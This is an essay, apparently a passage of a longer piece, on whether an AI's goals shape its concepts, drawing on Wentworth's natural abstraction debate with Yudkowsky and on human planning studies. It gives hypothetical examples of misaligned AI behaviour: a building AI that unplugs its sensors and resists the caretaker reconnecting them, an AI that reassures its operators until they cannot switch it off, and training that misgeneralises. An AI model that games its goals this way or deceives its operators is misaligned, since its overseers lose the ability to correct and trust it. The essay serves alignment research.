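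The researchers would need many hidden properties, including some that resembled each goal's subject matter, because a single property might happen to suit one of the goals. As a control, they could give stones random labels with no other effects. An agent that seemed to predict these labels for new stones must have found an unintended clue.

In a second part of the experiment, the researchers would put the same agents in a world with stone families, offer no payment, and see which agents learned about the families unprompted. If the squiggle agents learned about families only when paid, their goal would affect what they learned without limiting what they could learn.

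Agents with different goals would also see different things during training because they would visit different places. A squiggle agent might learn slowly because it had rarely handled stones, not because it wanted squiggles. The researchers could reduce this problem by training some of the agents on identical recordings of the world. They would also need to check that each agent had acquired the intended goal, for example by letting it choose between a tower and a squiggle in unfamiliar surroundings.

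Starting with copies of an existing language model and giving each a different goal through further training would take much less compute. But all the copies would have learned their concepts from the same human text before their goals diverged. If they then learned about the stones equally fast, the shared text might be the reason.

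## What the final goal still determines

Even if that experiment supported Wentworth's view, with squiggle agents learning about the stone families as fast as tower agents once they had a reason to, the two groups might end up with different concepts. The squiggle agents might have a concept of "squiggly enough" that no tower agent would need.

### Shared and specialised concepts

The commenter who thought the box of gas was too easy an example also doubted that instrumental convergence would give different agents the same concepts. Instrumental convergence is about the instrumental goals an agent might have, but a limited agent learns what the instrumental goals it actually has require. Two AIs might both find some knowledge of shipping useful, but only the one that has to move ore by sea will learn about demurrage, the fee for keeping a ship too long in port.

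Wentworth expects a capable AI to track the most broadly relevant abstractions, whatever it is doing, which partly answers this. If he is right, agents would share a core of concepts and differ in the rest.

How alike they are depends on the size of that core. Suppose two agents each track 100 abstractions, and 40 of these help with nearly every task. Each agent chooses its other 60 from 10,000 specialised abstractions to suit its own projects. If the projects are unrelated, the agents will have on average only 0.36 of these in common, so they will usually share just the core 40. With a core of 90, they would share at least 90. Soto wanted to know the real proportion of core abstractions, but neither Wentworth nor the commenter estimated it.

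For Wentworth's purposes, which concepts are in the core may matter more than how many there are. Researchers who want to point an AI at its user's intentions need it to have a concept of intentions, but not a concept of demurrage.

### What people notice in a maze

Psychologists have measured how a goal directs people's attention. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, proposed that people choose a few details of a task to think about and plan as if the others didn't exist. They call this simplified picture a construal. In their example, someone dragging a coffee table across a living room makes a simple plan that leaves out the couch, and backs into it.

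A good construal leads to a plan that works and contains as few details as possible:

value of construal c = U(π_c) − |c|

Here, π_c is the best plan according to the construal, U is how well that plan works in the real task, and |c| is the number of details in the construal.

Suppose someone crossing a maze loses one point for each step and one for each obstacle they consider. A clear route on the left takes 16 steps. A route on the right looks shorter, but an obstacle near its far end blocks it. If they consider this obstacle, they go left and score −17. If they ignore it, they go right, get stuck and keep losing points. Also considering a second obstacle, in a corner that neither route passes, would lower the score to −18 without improving the plan. The best construal therefore includes the first obstacle, although the best route goes nowhere near it, and leaves out the second.

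This allows more simplification than state abstractions that preserve the best plan do. If ignoring an obstacle adds half a step on average, the obstacle does affect the result, but thinking about it takes more effort than it saves.

Ho and colleagues tested their theory by asking people to move a blue dot through mazes. The walls in the centre stayed the same, but the start, the goal and the other obstacles changed each time. In the first experiment, 161 participants each solved 12 mazes with seven obstacles. They could see the whole maze, and afterwards they rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. They generally reported more awareness of the obstacles that, according to the theory, a good planner would think about.

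People might also remember an obstacle because it caught their eye or because they passed it, so the researchers designed mazes in which some important obstacles were far from the best route. After each maze, 78 participants saw two obstacles and picked the one they thought had been in it. The theory helped predict how accurate and how confident they were.

For comparison, 88 other people looked at the same patterns for as long as the planners had, but had no route to plan, and another 80 followed a trail of "breadcrumbs" along a path that one of the planners had taken. What these two groups remembered didn't fully account for the planners' answers, and the theory explained some of the difference.

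In another version, the obstacles stayed hidden until participants moved the mouse over them. The theory predicted which obstacles people would uncover and how long they would look at them, so the evidence doesn't come from memory alone.

Ho and colleagues calculated the best construal by making a plan for every possible combination of obstacles (128 in a maze with seven obstacles). They did not claim that people do this, and left open how people find a good construal. *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (2026) offers a rival account, in which people add objects to their mental picture as they need them. This account better fits the data on which obstacles people uncovered, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.95 in the two experiments, compared with 0.65 and 0.74 for the older theory. The two accounts differ on how people select details, but in both, the selection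 depends on where the person is trying to go.

The participants paid attention to different obstacles whenever the maze and its goal changed, which fits Wentworth's distinction between what an agent tracks and what it can learn. But they all already knew what an obstacle was, so the experiments show that a proximate goal affects which objects people notice. They don't show that it affects which concepts people can form.

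Ignoring something for years could have a more lasting effect, because an AI might later be capable of forming a concept of it but lack the data.

### Goals that need their own concepts

So far, the goal has only determined which natural abstractions an AI uses, but the same commenter pointed out that a final goal might require an unnatural one. According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. An AI could therefore use natural abstractions to obtain electricity and a very unnatural one to decide what to do with it. Wentworth's claim covers only natural abstractions, so it doesn't imply that anyone else could learn the unnatural one.

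The commenter thought that people's most basic goals might all be about natural abstractions, because evolution shaped these goals to help people survive and reproduce. Cultural values might be different, such as those involving the concept of a kosher animal. Jewish dietary law permits land animals that have split hooves and chew the cud. Cows meet both conditions, while pigs have split hooves but don't chew the cud.

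Anyone who knows about hooves and cud can learn the rule from one sentence, and an AI that had to predict what a kosher butcher would stock could work it out from examples. So outsiders can easily learn some concepts that they would be unlikely to think of themselves.

A molecular squiggle might be just as easy to learn. If it were a coil of 14 carbon atoms, a chemist could learn it from a drawing, and Wentworth would be right that he could understand it once he paid attention. But the commenter was worried about a goal with no short description in human terms. For example, accidents of training might leave an AI with thousands of unrelated preferences about the angles between atoms, so that it valued one coil and rejected another that looked the same to any chemist.

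The length of the goal's description sets a minimum on how much information an outsider needs to identify it. Suppose a researcher can show the AI two molecules at a time and learn which it prefers. Each answer gives at most one bit. If the goal is one of about a million equally likely candidates, 20 well-chosen questions could be enough. If its shortest description in the researcher's terms is a million bits long, the researcher will generally need about a million answers.

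An approximate description would let the researcher predict most of the AI's choices between ordinary molecules. But a powerful AI would search for the molecules it valued most, and these might be unusual ones for which the description was wrong.

### Could an outsider identify the goal?

An outsider usually can't question an AI like this and has to infer its goal from what it does. Instrumental convergence makes that difficult, because a squiggle maximiser and an AI that wanted to eradicate malaria might both spend years doing little except earning money and buying computers.

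A commenter on LessWrong imagined two machines that both paint things blue. Someone then installs a button that changes people's brains so that everything looks blue to them. One machine presses the button and stops painting, while the other ignores it and keeps painting. The first machine's goal was to make things look blue to people, but nobody could have known this from watching it paint.

Even a thermostat's behaviour fits several goals. A commenter on Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024) pointed out that one could describe its goal as the right temperature at its sensor, in the whole room or throughout the world.

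Attention also makes it harder to infer goals from behaviour. A driver who cuts in front of a cyclist may not care about cyclists or may not have seen this one. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) builds on work by Ho and colleagues to estimate, from people's behaviour, how their attention departs from what the task requires. A similar method might help with AI systems, but the observer would have to infer what the AI had noticed as well as what it wanted.

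Researchers could instead look inside the AI. One method uses sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into many features in the hope that each corresponds to a concept. In 2024, a researcher who had led a study of this method on GPT-4 warned, in the comments under Wentworth's post, that people often misread the results. For example, one unit in an older model, GPT-2, responded to phrases such as "don't stop" and "won't stop". It looked like a unit for the word "stop" because the examples that activated it had that word in common, but it stayed inactive for most uses of the word.

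An unfamiliar goal would be even easier to misread, because researchers would tend to give it the nearest familiar label. To check the label, they would have to test whether the AI also responded to other cases that fit it.

### Replacing a goal nobody understands

Wentworth's plan is to redirect an AI's search, so researchers may not need to understand its old goal. Someone changing a satnav's destination has to find where the device stores it, but doesn't need to know anything about the town currently entered. Researchers might locate an AI's goal by changing one component at a time and seeing which changes redirect all of its plans.

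The commenter's view that researchers must first identify the old target is more persuasive if the AI doesn't store its goal in one place. Another commenter, under Wentworth's post, expected AI systems to contain many patched-together methods of getting results rather than one search with a replaceable target. In such a system, researchers who replaced the main target might leave dozens of habits that still favoured squiggles. They would find these habits more easily if they could recognise a squiggle.

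The new target also has to mean the same thing to the AI as it does to the researchers. In the post, Wentworth considered a case where natural abstraction failed badly and an AI had a final goal of keeping humans around. The AI would use its own concept of a human, so it might replace people with something that fitted that concept but needed fewer resources. He considered a 99% chance of doom reasonable in such a world. He gave about a 10–20% chance that AI concepts are as alien as he thought Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, believed them to be.

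### Concepts that refer to the agent itself

In a reply under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky predicted that the amount of overlap depends on what a concept is for.

| Kind of concept | Example | Overlap Yudkowsky expected |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts for predicting the natural world | Electron | Noticeable |
| Concepts about possible actions | Something to sit on | Decreasing |
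| Concepts that partly describe the thinker | Easy to understand | Much less |

The second kind includes affordances, which are the actions that something makes possible for a particular agent. A tenant might see a radiator as a place to dry socks, while the building's AI might see it as a way to move heat from the boiler to flat 9.

The third kind is reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend partly on the thinker's own internal workings. In the discussion, "appealing" was given as an example of a reflective concept, and "apple", "gluon" and "marriage" as examples of concepts that are not reflective.

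Yudkowsky argued that easiness isn't a property of the environment. People find things easy or hard partly because understanding takes effort, and an AI might have nothing like effort. It might classify problems by how well each of seven kinds of method works on them, or by whether it can predict them at all. He added that "easy to understand" is a fairly general idea, so he wouldn't be surprised to find some counterpart in an AI.

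His larger concern was that human values and corrigibility (an AI's willingness to let people correct it) are also heavily reflective. Much of what people want concerns their own feelings, such as happiness and pain, or control over their own futures. By contrast, a robot whose goal is to minimize the amount of blue in the universe needs to think about itself only if it is blue.

A squiggle maximiser is more like this robot than like a person. If squiggles are just molecules of a certain shape, the goal doesn't refer to the AI's inner workings, so people might understand what the AI wants more easily than the AI would understand what they want.

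Several commenters thought Yudkowsky had overstated the difficulty. They argued that what people find easy to understand is a fact about people, who are part of the AI's environment, so an AI could learn it the same way it learns about boilers. One commenter expected that they could predict what an extraterrestrial species would find easy to understand without using the mental machinery people use to reflect on themselves.

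One argument is that any AI that has to predict people will probably represent their values explicitly, including values they fail to live up to. A teacher predicting which mistakes students will make on a problem benefits from knowing the right answer, even if no student gets it. Similarly, knowing what people are trying to say about their values would help an AI predict what they actually say.

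Wentworth answered Yudkowsky about a year and a half later. He thought one could argue that "easy for a human to understand" is a natural concept for any mind that has to predict people, though he wasn't confident. But he thought it was obvious that an AI wouldn't use the concept in its own thinking the way people do.

The building's AI might correctly predict that Mr Patel in flat 12 will find the new heating tariff hard to understand, and send him a simpler letter. Mr Patel applies the same concept to himself when he puts the letter aside until he is less tired. The AI might never have a reason to apply it to itself. Researchers who found the concept inside the AI would be wrong to assume that the AI used it to manage its own work.

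Most of this divergence has little to do with goals. Two AIs of the same design might share their reflective concepts even if one wanted squiggles and the other wanted to cure malaria, because the concepts would describe similar machinery. Yudkowsky's prediction is therefore a stronger objection to the claim that AIs will share people's concepts than to the claim that an AI's goals make little difference. An agent's body and tools determine its affordances, but its goals influence which of them are worth having a concept for.

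### Goals that give an agent no reason to learn

A final goal can also remove the incentive for general intelligence. The formula that Ho and colleagues used for mazes lowers a construal's score for every detail it includes, so if no detail would improve the plan, the best construal is empty. A thermostat is close to this case because its goal is so narrow.

The importance of a goal matters as well as its narrowness. Suppose an agent wastes half a step if it ignores an obstacle, and loses one point if it stops to think about it. If each step loses one point, thinking about the obstacle saves only half a point, so it isn't worthwhile. If each step loses ten points, thinking about it saves five. An agent with more at stake therefore has reason to notice more, even if its goal has the same content.

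An agent whose goal ends soon may not have time to benefit from what it learns. Suppose the building's AI needs 30 minutes of computing to form the concept "column 3", which then saves it two minutes of computing each time a radiator fails. The AI recovers those 30 minutes after 15 failures. If a radiator fails once a month and the owner plans to replace the AI after a year, an AI whose only goal is to minimize its computing time would do better without the concept.

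An AI can even achieve some goals by keeping itself ignorant. Suppose the owner tells the AI to keep cold temperatures out of its records, intending it to keep the flats warm. An AI that took the literal instruction as its goal could unplug the sensors. It would then not need to understand radiators, and learning which flats were cold would not help it.

But the incentive can return if the goal has to stay achieved. When the caretaker plugs the sensors back in, the AI has to find out who did it and how to stop them next time.

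### Understanding without caring

An AI can understand what people value without valuing it too. A commenter under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* gave the example of a neighbour who would be very happy to receive $10,000 from him. The commenter fully understood this, but the neighbour had no way to make him want to hand over the money.

Understanding people might even make an indifferent AI more dangerous. Another commenter argued that an AI with completely alien concepts couldn't learn from human books, even about electrons. It would have to redo centuries of science and couldn't manipulate people effectively, so they would have plenty of time to unplug it. If that is right, the AIs that could do serious harm soon are the ones that understand people well. A squiggle maximiser that knew what its operators feared could reassure them until they could no longer switch it off.

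Alignment researchers could also use this understanding. If an AI represented human values explicitly to predict people, researchers with good enough tools could find that representation and try to make it the AI's target. The commenter who made this point saw little reason to expect the AI's own values to resemble that representation by default.

Yudkowsky doubted that current training methods could reliably give an AI any goal its developers chose, even if the AI already had a suitable concept. He guessed that this was where he and Wentworth disagreed most. Wentworth replied that he didn't expect training to do this either, and that his hopes mostly rested on other methods, such as redirecting the search.

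One participant in the discussion explained how training could go wrong in an AI that models the world as quantum fields. Suppose its developers reward it for matching a philosopher's moral judgements. They hope it will learn to predict what the philosopher believes, but it might learn to predict the sound waves in the part of the room where the philosopher stands. Both predictions give the same answers during training. After the philosopher goes home, the sound waves there are unrelated to morality, but the AI may keep acting on its predictions of them.

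Another participant thought this would be unlikely in practice. An AI trained on a great deal of English has a strong incentive to translate accurately between its own concepts and ordinary language. Developers also test their systems on examples kept out of training, and would have a financial reason to fix a system that failed after release. The first participant answered that such tests usually come from the same source as the training examples. If the philosopher was in the room for all the examples, an AI that had learned to predict the sound waves would pass every test.
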